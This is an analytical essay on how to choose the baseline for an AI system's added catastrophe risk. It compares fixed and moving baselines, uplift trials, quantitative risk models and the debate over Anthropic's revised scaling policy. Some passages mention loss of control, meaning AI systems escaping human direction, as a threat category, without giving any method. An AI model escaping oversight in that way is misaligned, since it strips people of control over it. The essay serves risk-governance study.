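# Choosing the baseline against which an AI system's added catastrophe risk is measured

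## What added risk means and why it needs a baseline

People who assess an advanced AI system often want to know how much it raises the chance of a catastrophe. This added risk is the probability of a catastrophe in a world with the system minus the probability in some other world, called the baseline. There are several possible baselines, so two people who agree on every fact about a system can still disagree about how much risk it adds if they choose different ones.

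### Catastrophe, time horizon and difference

Measuring catastrophe risk requires first defining a catastrophe, for instance as "an event that kills at least a million people". Catastrophe risk, or absolute risk, is the probability that the defined catastrophe happens within a stated time horizon, whatever its cause. For example, an engineered pandemic counts whether or not its makers used the AI system under assessment.

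Added catastrophe risk is narrower than the usual notion of risk, which combines likelihood with severity. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour over a specified time horizon, so a likely small harm and an unlikely huge one can carry equal risk. Defining the catastrophe beforehand largely fixes the severity and leaves a single probability to estimate.

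The time horizon matters as much as the definition. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that aviation measures risk per flight-hour and the nuclear industry per reactor-year. For AI, they tentatively suggest twelve months, which would fit the business cycle, but they acknowledge a problem: a group may need several years to develop a biological weapon, so an attack that began with help from this year's model could go uncounted. Shorter horizons also give smaller numbers. A risk of 4% over ten years, spread evenly, is about 0.4% a year, and a reader who sees only the second figure may think the system is ten times safer than it is.

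Koessler and her co-authors also ask for a rule about which causal effects count. Simply subtracting the baseline risk includes every consequence of deployment, however indirect. They suggest that a risk limit might cover only first-order effects, which would exclude, for example, harm to workers whom AI displaces.

With those choices made, the definition is one line:

added risk = P(catastrophe by time T if the system is deployed) − P(catastrophe by time T in the baseline)

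Company safety policies call this quantity marginal risk. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies the same subtraction to an office that evaluates tenders, where marginal risk is the risk of the process with AI and a human minus the risk of the earlier process with humans only. The office can look up how the earlier process went, but nobody has comparable records of a decade without a given AI system, so for catastrophes an assessor has to estimate both the risk with the system and the risk without it.

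### Guaranteed-safe AI and the bound it yields

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for holding AI systems to the kind of quantitative safety standard that aircraft and nuclear plants have to meet. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper, define the family and argue that testing alone cannot reach that standard, since testers may fail to find a serious fault that is there. They want three components instead:

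- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable and with what probability;
- a verifier, which proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

One of their examples concerns the synthesis of DNA and other biological molecules to order. The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen or toxin, and to accept useful ones. The check for each sequence is whether its risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound.

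In the formal version, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a world model and a policy. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. The verifier computes or estimates the number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set. Dalrymple and his co-authors grade verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. At level 9, the verifier produces a sound bound, a figure that the true probability of failure does not exceed.

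"True" here means true in the world model. If the model is wrong, the bound weakens, and a footnote in the paper shows how fast. Suppose the model errs with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model then meets it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, the guaranteed probability is about 37%. The guarantee therefore weakens over long horizons, and the paper raises the option of deploying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down.

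Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave the question of how much risk is acceptable to "collective deliberation". They name no baseline for that risk, though two passages come close. The first, in an appendix, defines an event as causing harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a "default utility" and some alternative event would have led to a better one. The default utility represents what is normal in the given context, and whoever builds the model has to supply it. The second passage summarises the AI safety levels of the company Anthropic, which compare a model's dangers with "non-AI baselines" such as search engines and textbooks. Neither passage gives the public a baseline to subtract when deliberating about the risk of a global catastrophe over a decade.

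Omitting the baseline does no harm if the criterion is absolute, such as a public demand that the probability of catastrophe stay below one in a thousand. But if the public demands that a system add no more than one in a thousand to that probability, someone has to include a second world, the baseline, in the world model. Bounding the difference in risk between two worlds, only one of which will ever exist, is harder than bounding one probability.

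The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, runs a research programme along these lines, and its thesis does include a baseline. In the founding version, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) gives the example of a bound on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. The programme has since changed course. In the May 2026 version of the thesis, Ammann judges that timely international consensus on deploying powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers is less likely than before. That version still includes the comparison, as a bound on harm "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual".

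"Doing nothing" is a clear enough baseline for a power-grid controller over an afternoon, because little else changes in that time. For a general-purpose system over ten years, it could mean that technology stands still or that everyone else carries on, which are two very different scenarios.

ARIA's example also differs from added risk in how it treats prevented disasters. If, across a hundred equally likely futures, a controller causes two disasters that inaction would have avoided and prevents three that inaction would have allowed, its added risk is minus one percentage point. The specification in the 2024 thesis covers only people whom inaction would have left unharmed, so the three prevented disasters don't offset the two caused ones. Somebody who thinks it wrong to trade one group's safety for another's may prefer that version, because added risk as defined above permits the trade.

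### Four baselines and an invented example

The numbers in the table below are invented. They describe one AI system and a world where the ten-year catastrophe risk is 4.0% with that system deployed.

| Baseline | What happens in the baseline world | Ten-year risk there | Risk the system adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-deployment baseline | The developer withholds the system, and the available technology stays fixed at a stated date | 1.5% | 2.5 points |
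| Status quo trajectory | The developer withholds the system, and the rest of the world develops as forecast, including other developers' releases | 3.8% | 0.2 points |
| Competitor baseline | A named rival system serves the same uses in place of the system assessed | 4.5% | −0.5 points |
| Coordinated-pause baseline | No developer deploys a comparable system for a stated period | 2.0% | 2.0 points |

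The system and the 4.0% are the same in every row. Depending on the baseline, an advocate can truthfully say that the system makes the world safer, and a critic can truthfully say that it adds two and a half percentage points of catastrophe risk.

Not all of these worlds could come about. The status quo trajectory could, because it is what happens if the developer decides against deployment and everyone else does what they were already going to do. The competitor baseline could come about if the rival system exists and users would switch to it. If the rival is only rumoured, or half the users would go without, this baseline serves only as a point of comparison. The competitor baseline can also be riskier than the status quo trajectory in the example, because it assumes the rival replaces the system in every use, while on the trajectory some of those uses stop.

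A coordinated pause is also possible, but only if several developers act together or governments force them to, so a single company can't choose it. Over ten years, the no-deployment baseline is useful only for comparison, because nobody can freeze the world's technology for that long.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a world with no significant use of AI as its baseline, and compares it with one in which every attacker in the scenario uses AI fully. Neither world is a forecast, but comparing them is useful for measuring how much AI could contribute to cybercrime. The comparison does not show what one company's release would change.

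The invented figures show how much those two quantities can differ. Of the 2.5 points of risk added relative to the no-deployment baseline, 2.3 (3.8 minus 1.5) would be added whether or not this developer deploys, and its own decision adds the other 0.2. Using 2.5 as the effect of the decision would attribute the rest of the industry's risk to one company, while 0.2 leaves out nearly all of the danger of such technology.

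Whether loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human direction, has a baseline risk above zero depends on which baseline is chosen. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds its baselines largely from historic frequencies of events without language models, and makes an exception for loss of control because it has no such history. Koessler's group likewise separates dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, from dangers that it creates. If the baseline is a world without AI, the risk of losing control of an AI is zero, and added risk equals absolute risk. If it is the status quo trajectory, other developers' systems could also escape control, so that risk still has to be subtracted from the absolute risk.

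Developers do not all use the same baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that they make comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. Two companies that each report a small marginal risk may therefore have measured different things.

### Percentage points and ratios

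Added risk should be stated in percentage points, because a relative increase doesn't show how large the risk was to begin with. Koessler and colleagues argue for this by pointing out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be much worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks already kill so many more people.

Suppose a second invented system raises the risk of some catastrophe from 0.001% to 0.003%, which triples the risk but adds only 0.002 percentage points. Measured against the status quo trajectory, the system in the table multiplies the risk by only about 1.05 but adds 0.2 percentage points, a hundred times as much. If each catastrophe would kill a million people, the second system adds 20 expected deaths and the system in the table adds 2,000.

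A limit set as a ratio also loosens as the world gets more dangerous. A rule that no system may raise catastrophe risk by more than 5% of its baseline value permits an increase of 0.075 percentage points when the baseline is 1.5%, and 0.19 points when it is 3.8%. The ratio is undefined when the baseline is zero. In ordinary speech, "a 5% increase" is also ambiguous, since an increase from 4% could be to 4.2% or to 9%.

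Ratios are useful earlier in the work. If an experiment shows that access to a model doubles a novice's chance of completing some step towards a weapon, a risk modeller can multiply the probability of that step by two. But the overall result must be converted to percentage points before anyone can weigh it against a benefit or another danger.

### Added risk and total risk

A limit on added risk does not limit total risk. Suppose a regulator forbids any release that adds more than 0.25 percentage points of catastrophe risk relative to the status quo trajectory. The system in the table passes, in a world whose catastrophe risk is 4.0%. It would also pass if the trajectory's risk were 30% and the system raised it to 30.2%.

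The level of risk can rise a long way over a series of releases. A fixed baseline stays at one date. A moving baseline resets after each release, so each new system is compared with a world that already contains the last one. If the risk starts at 1.5% and each release adds 0.2 percentage points, twenty releases in a row satisfy the 0.25-point rule against a moving baseline, and the risk ends at 5.5%. Against a baseline fixed at the start, the second release fails because the first two together have added 0.4 points.

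*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to "an exponential growth in risk". Growth is linear if the limit on added risk is set in percentage points, as in the example, but exponential if it is set as a ratio, because each permitted increase then enlarges the next. Twenty relative increases of 5% take a 1.5% risk to about 4.0%. Risk rises under either kind of limit, and Ziosi and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" dynamic in which absolute risk increases across the field without anyone detecting it.

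According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model that merely replicates capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere has minimal net added risk. That may well be correct, but it doesn't show that the total risk is low, because those capabilities may have become available through a series of earlier releases, each also judged to add minimal risk.

Other industries have two ways round this. One is to permit no added risk. Ziosi's group cites a principle in European transport regulation that requires a new system to bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. This works well when a new train replaces an old one, but AI models tend to remain in use alongside their predecessors, especially open models, because nobody can recall the copies. The other way is to set an absolute limit. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member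 of the public above one in ten thousand per plant-year as unacceptable, regardless of the danger from neighbouring plants.

The nuclear limit, however, covers only the risk from one plant, while catastrophe risk as defined here covers risk from all sources. If the ceiling were 3%, total risk in the table would exceed it whether the developer deployed (4.0%) or held back (3.8%). Only a pause or a halt to the technology would bring the risk under the ceiling, and that developer can't bring about either.

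## Comparing with a world without the system

In the invented example, the no-deployment baseline gave the largest added risk because it counts everything AI has contributed since a stated date, regardless of who built it.

### The case for a comparison that stays put

A baseline fixed at one date makes assessments comparable over the years. Suppose a developer reports 1.2 points of added risk in January and 1.5 in July, both relative to the world of 2023. Readers can see that the total is 1.5 points, up 0.3 since January. If the developer had reset its baseline in January, the July report would show only the 0.3-point rise, and readers would need every earlier report to work out the total.

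Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies allow for the risk they expect from competitors' future systems, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. With the world of 2023 as the baseline, a company also can't use a rival's conduct to excuse its own, because a reckless release in 2026 doesn't change the world of 2023. The rival's release even increases the added risk measured for the company's own system, because the world with that system in it now contains the rival's system too.

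The blog post *marginal risk is bs* makes the moral point with a virus laboratory so insecure that it has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic each month, or about 11% a year. That risk would be no more acceptable if the laboratory next door were just as careless. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from aviation, where a company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it reduce its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

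Williams and colleagues also mention an exception from biology. Where several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk of one more laboratory fairly low. But Williams and colleagues point out that those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight, and frontier AI developers do not. The analogy between laboratories and AI developers is therefore more convincing when the laboratories are unsupervised.

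### Fixing a date

"A world without AI" is too vague to measure against, since banks and email providers used machine learning long before chatbots. Assessors therefore need to name a date. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) describe two options. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, so it changes whenever someone releases a more dangerous one. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. They recommend that developers specify it and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

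The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes much the same choice. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under what it calls a static historical standard, a developer sets its risk threshold once and never adjusts it. Under a marginal risk assessment, the developer considers only what its model adds to what is already possible. The Forum thus calls risk "marginal" only when it is measured against a moving baseline, while Williams's group and others use the word for a difference from any baseline.

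The Forum says static standards offer consistency and clear benchmarks. But it argues that they could handicap a developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards, that developers may be unable to sustain them without industry-wide rules, and that real threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. It also worries that marginal assessment could lead to "risk creep", in which small increases in risk compound.

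Of the six companies in the Forum's survey, only Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline, and only for judging a model before safeguards. For the safeguards themselves, Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to reconsider its requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with whatever tools were currently available.

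Anthropic has since rewritten that policy. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that helps people develop novel chemical or biological weapons, particularly ones that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would "otherwise" require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The year 2023 now appears in a footnote, which explains that "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with access only to the best AI models of that year.

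The footnote gives the date only as an example. The threshold for weapons that are not novel has no date. It covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, but does not specify what those people would have used instead. Another threshold in the same policy, for automated research, uses a historical rate. Anthropic would treat AI progress as dramatically accelerated if it ran at double both the expected pace and the fastest extended pace on record without significant help from AI.

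### What an assessment has to contain

The practice of measuring risk against a baseline spread in AI policy after Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for it. Their subject was open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. People were arguing over whether such models help criminals and terrorists, and the framework was meant to make those arguments comparable. It has six steps, which an assessor takes for one kind of misuse at a time:

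1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models raise the risk beyond that.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Steps 2 and 3 describe the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues require them because a model that gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen may only be repeating what is on Wikipedia. They applied the framework to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though their findings may still be correct.

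The framework can also point to a high marginal risk. In preliminary analyses, its developers judged the risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, where attackers and defenders had used automated tools for years. They judged it considerable for sexualised images of real people made without consent, because open models had made such images far easier to produce and defending against them looked hard.

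They measure open models against earlier technology, closed models or "other relevant reference points", so their baseline is not strictly a world without AI. Somebody who wants the no-deployment baseline has to exclude closed models as well, and then find evidence for step 4. The two main ways to do that are to run an experiment in which some people go without AI, or to calculate the risk starting from attackers who had no AI.

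### Uplift trials

An uplift trial gives one group access to AI and withholds it from another. The group without access stands in for the baseline world, so the rules for that group set the baseline. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, studies of chemical, biological and cyber dangers typically compare a model with what people can find by searching the internet.

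*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to work with or without language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted five tasks that together imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, without being taught how. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

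The control group could use search engines, public databases, preprint servers, educational sites, online textbooks and YouTube. Its members could read forums and social media but not post, comment or vote. Firewalls blocked all known tools based on language models, including the AI summaries on search pages. The rules forbade email, messaging, chatrooms and any other way of asking a person for help. Participants were also not allowed to study the tasks outside the sessions. The other group had the same resources plus frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests) switched off.

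Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, this interval corresponds to a rate with models of about 1.6% to 17%. The trial is therefore compatible both with models hindering novices and with models more than doubling their success rate.

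One problem is that so few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After the fact, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models raise success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps monitored. A modest benefit looks more likely than none, but a fivefold or tenfold increase looks unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

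This control group is a hybrid no-deployment baseline, because its members had the web of 2025 but no language models of any year and nobody to ask for help. A real novice in 2023 could have emailed a graduate student. If a model partly replaces such a helper, denying helpers to both groups makes the model look more useful than it would be in practice. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial did not measure any help that models give with those tasks.

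The group with models could switch freely between three companies' products. The result therefore estimates what the technology as a whole adds to a novice's chances, which is what a no-deployment baseline requires. It doesn't estimate what any one company's release adds, because if that company had withheld its models, participants could have used another's.

### Risk models

A completion rate measured in a laboratory doesn't give the probability of a catastrophe, because it leaves out how many people would try, how often, and what would happen if they succeeded. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the organisation SaferAI, describes a six-step method for estimating those quantities, starting from attackers who make little or no use of AI.

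1. The modellers choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. In cybersecurity this could give 560 combinations, which they cut down using historical data and plausibility.
2. They break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The probability of success is itself a chain of steps.
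3. They estimate every quantity for attackers without AI, using historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports. This is the baseline.
4. They pick indicators of what an AI model can do, mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. They ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model able to solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts estimate alone, discuss their answers and then revise them.
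6. They combine the estimates by simulation. The output is a distribution, from which they can state, for example, the probability that annual damage exceeds a given sum.

The quantities multiply, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt a type of ransomware attack twice a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The baseline damage is $10 million a year. Suppose AI then raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to three a year, the success rate to 8% and the cost per success to $1.2 million. No quantity has risen by more than 60%, but the annual damage is now about $34.6 million. AI has added $24.6 million, and an uplift trial that measured only the success rate would have missed more than half of that increase.

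The no-deployment baseline has a practical advantage in the third step because there are records of past incidents. In one check, the SaferAI team gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probability estimates, three of them falsified, and the expert objected to all three false ones. This is encouraging, but it was only one expert, in a field with many incidents to compare against. There are few records for biological weapons, but the lack of attacks in recent years at least puts an upper limit on the baseline.

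The fifth step depends much more on judgement. Experts have to imagine a criminal group using a model of a given ability and estimate how likely the group is to succeed. The SaferAI team would in principle use uplift trials here too, but it relied on benchmarks because trials are expensive and their results apply to particular models and so quickly go out of date. For example, Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025 in their trial, and they caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

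### Objections to a baseline in the past

As the invented example showed, this baseline does not measure the effect of one developer's decision, because withholding a system can't bring back the world of 2023.

People who favour this baseline can point to climate agreements, which limit warming relative to pre-industrial temperatures. No government expects to restore those temperatures, but the comparison tracks how far the change has gone. A public deciding whether AI as a whole has become too dangerous needs a similar measure.

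A related difficulty, and a harder one to answer, is that knowledge of even a fixed baseline gets worse over time. Records of attackers without AI grow older every year, and people who work without AI become harder to find. Even with firewalls, four of the 76 people in the control group told Hong and colleagues that they had occasionally used AI tools to study. Leaving those four out did not change the conclusions. A trial in 2030 would probably have more such cases, and its control group might be unusually bad at working without tools that everyone else takes for granted.

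Other technology has also advanced since 2023. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper for reasons unrelated to AI, subtracting the 2023 risk from the 2026 risk wrongly attributes the difference to AI. The usual remedy is to restrict only the AI in the baseline. The footnote in Anthropic's policy does this, since it limits which AI models people can use and mentions no other restrictions. The control group with its 2025 web did something similar. This works well unless AI itself has helped make the equipment cheaper. The assessor then has to decide whether the baseline uses the old price or the new one, and should say which.

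Defences have also changed since the 2023 baseline, because defenders as well as attackers now use AI that neither had then. Kapoor and colleagues included their fifth step for this reason, and they cite work that used language models to extend a widely used tool for finding software bugs before criminals do. If a model gives AI to every attacker, as *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* does, it must also give AI to the defenders, or its estimate will be too high. In the ransomware example, if defenders with AI push the success rate back down from 8% to 4%, the annual damage falls to about $17.3 million, and AI has added $7.3 million instead of $24.6 million.

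This objection applies to careless estimates more than to the baseline itself. The definition of added risk compares two whole worlds, so better defences belong in the world with the system. In the SaferAI methodology, experts consider which existing defences would still work against attackers with better models. It is harder to find evidence for predicting which new defences people will build and how many small businesses will install them. In its analysis of software flaws, Kapoor's group assumes that defenders will keep investing and keep their better access to the best tools. If either assumption fails, the low risk the group found could rise without any change in the models.

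The remaining objection is that the world loses a system's benefits when a developer withholds it. An AI system might help detect an outbreak early or speed up a vaccine, in which case the world without it would have more catastrophic pandemics. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh benefits against risks and ignores the benefits lost by not releasing a model. Uplift trials have the same gap, since they test whether people can do dangerous things and not whether anyone can prevent them.

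Added risk as defined here already accounts for averted catastrophes, so a figure that leaves them out is again missing evidence. If the estimates of harm are sound, a figure that counts only the catastrophes a system causes can't be lower than its true added risk. A system that meets a limit on this harm-only figure would therefore also meet it with averted catastrophes counted. A system that exceeds the limit might still make the world safer, and a regulator that wants to allow for this can ask the developer for evidence of the catastrophes its system would avert.

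A baseline in the past also gives developers credit for risk reductions that other companies' AI produced. If the baseline is 2023 and one company's AI averts a pandemic through vaccine research, the added risk falls for every developer, including one whose own products have only helped attackers. Assessors can make this visible by reporting caused and averted risk separately and naming the systems responsible for each.

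## Comparing with the course the world is already on

On the status quo trajectory, one developer withholds its system and the others carry on with their plans. The added risk is only what that developer's decision contributes, 0.2 percentage points in the invented example.

People who favour this baseline think we should judge a decision by what it changes. The law often works this way. Koessler and colleagues mention the "but-for" test of whether the harm would have occurred without the model. If a terrorist group would have used a rival's model instead and succeeded just as easily, the release made no difference to that attack.

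Other developers do release systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists at least seven new models released in February 2026 by five companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developers Alibaba and Z.ai. If any one of these companies had released nothing that month, five or six of the seven models would still have been released.

This baseline also has the practical advantage that its forecasts can be checked. A forecast that rivals will match a system within four months can be compared with what has happened by then, and a developer whose forecasts keep proving wrong will find it harder to rely on its next one.

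### Risk brought forward

If rivals will soon have the same capability, a release may bring risk forward in time instead of creating it. Suppose a new capability carries a hazard of 0.4 percentage points a year, meaning that each year in which it is available brings a 0.4% chance of catastrophe. Rivals will reach it in four months. If the developer releases its system now, the world is exposed for the whole of the next ten years, which gives a risk of about 4.0%. If it withholds the system, the exposure lasts nine years and eight months, which gives about 3.87%. The added risk is the hazard over the four months between:

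0.4 points a year × 4/12 of a year ≈ 0.13 points

Relative to a world that never gets the capability, the same release adds the full 4.0 points, or thirty times as much.

The release adds the same 0.13 points over any horizon longer than four months, but their share of the total risk shrinks as the horizon lengthens. Over one year they are a third of the risk with the system deployed, and over ten years they are about 3%. Over three months the release accounts for all of the risk, because no rival has caught up yet. A developer that wants its contribution to look small therefore has a reason to quote a long horizon.

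The calculation assumes that a second system with the same capability adds nothing to the hazard of the first. That is plausible for instructions that a terrorist group needs to obtain only once, but less plausible for loss of control, where each system might escape separately. If each system added its own 0.4 points a year, this release would add 4.0 points over ten years regardless of what rivals did.

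It also assumes a constant hazard, but a delay can reduce the hazard if people use the time to prepare, which makes the delay more valuable. Suppose a year of preparation would cut the hazard from 0.4 to 0.1 points a year. If governments start preparing now whether or not the developer releases the system, withholding it avoids four months at the higher rate, so the release still adds 0.13 points. If governments start preparing only after someone releases the capability, the world goes through a full year at the higher rate either way, and the release adds four months at the lower rate, or about 0.03 points.

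### How long a lead lasts

The four months in the example match a published estimate. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the most capable open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

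Other estimates of the lag range from three to seven months. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* gives an average of around three months in October 2025. For cyber capabilities, it gives six to seven months as of 16 October 2026, based on GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. At the same hazard of 0.4 points a year, a three-month lag adds 0.10 points of risk and a seven-month lag adds 0.23. An assessor of cyber risk should use the cyber figure, since a general index may understate the lag in cyber capabilities.

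The lead between closed models can be much shorter. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out on 19 February 2026 with an index score of 156.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed two weeks later with 156.1, a difference well within the uncertainty of either score. Two weeks at 0.4 points a year is about 0.015 points. The relevant lag depends on the danger. If the danger comes from people removing a model's safeguards, the assessor needs to know when an open model will catch up, because anyone with the weights can modify them.

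All these lags were measured in a world where the leader had released its model. Rivals could study the product, see that the capability was achievable and raise money to match it. They may also have trained their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation, which Anthropic names as a concern for more capable models. Without the release, rivals might have taken longer to catch up, and the trajectory should use that longer time instead of the measured lag.

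Suppose rivals catch up four months after a release but would have needed seven months on their own. Without the release, the world would be free of the hazard for seven months, so the added risk rises from 0.13 to 0.23 points. The release may also speed up the next generation of systems. If that generation adds a further 1.0 point a year and arrives two months sooner because of the extra competition, the release adds another 0.17 points. The total is now 0.40 points, about three times the first estimate, although rivals still catch up in four months.

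### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's policy is the best-known company policy to use this baseline. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised safeguards that would bring the absolute risk of its own models down to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same, with an exception for cases where a rival lacked equivalent safeguards. In the third version, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic instead holds that what matters to society is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", and that this depends on several developers.

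Anthropic argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others continued without them. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. Its policy therefore separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to doing on its own.

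If others will soon deploy comparable systems anyway, a pause by one developer removes little risk. This part of the argument depends only on the status quo trajectory. The claim that a pause would make the world less safe also assumes that a developer at the frontier lowers the risk from everyone's systems, for example through research that others adopt.

The effect wouldn't have to be large. In the example, a release adds 0.13 points of catastrophe risk by exposing the world four months early. If staying at the frontier let the developer cut the hazard by 5% from the fifth month onwards, that would save about 0.19 points over the rest of the decade, for a net reduction of 0.06 points. The break-even point is a cut of about 3.4%. But if the benefit faded after two years, a 5% cut would save only about 0.03 points, too little to offset the release. Anthropic's policy includes no estimate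 of this benefit, and without one the argument shows only that a lone pause could make the world less safe.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, went further, saying it made no sense to stop if others were going ahead and Anthropic was "not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". It is hard for a leading developer to add no risk. Even a lead as short as the two weeks between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 would bring some risk forward if the capability were dangerous.

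### The defence and the criticism

Holden Karnofsky led the development of the third version and has defended it in detail. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out much of the reasoning. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Some of the safeguards may also have been unachievable. Karnofsky says that the highest security level defined by the research organisation RAND is not currently possible. A company that promised to wait until it reached such a level might wait for years, while rivals needed only months to overtake it.

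Karnofsky also thinks political conditions matter. He writes that the situation might be different if there were broad support for treating AI like nuclear power and slowing it as much as safety required, but that without this support "overreaching" can have serious drawbacks. According to thezvi's critical April 2026 blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky has written down circumstances in which he thinks a lone pause would be a good idea. But he objects to promising one in advance, when nobody knows enough to choose the conditions well.

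Dalrymple, lead author on the guaranteed-safe AI paper, took Anthropic's side. Writing online as davidad, he said in a comment quoted by thezvi that voluntary slowdowns had been a nice idea in 2024, when they could plausibly have been first steps towards an international agreement. He no longer finds that plausible, and thinks racing is now the right move even for safety.

thezvi accepts that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly if it was not going to keep the old promise. His main objection on the substance is that endorsing the logic of a race makes other developers less willing to bear costs for safety and encourages those who want to press on regardless. He also points out that the old exception applied when another developer had passed a danger threshold or was about to. Under the new policy, he argues, Anthropic could be the first to cross one, even where the added risk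 is not small.

The policy partly addresses that last point. Anthropic promises to delay if it has or will soon have a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The policy does not specify how many months count as significant, so it's unclear whether the four-month lead in the example would oblige Anthropic to wait.

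Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worries that if no fixed threshold halts development, danger could rise slowly without any single moment that sets off an alarm. The status quo trajectory is especially open to this problem because it is a moving baseline.

Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more favourable. They think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning. But they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also argue that if the problem is one of collective action, as the argument's supporters believe, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation that binds everyone, and they think it has so far done less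 than its own reasoning calls for. The new policy does require Anthropic to report its advocacy whenever the company relies partly on a comparison with others' risks.

### Which systems belong in the trajectory

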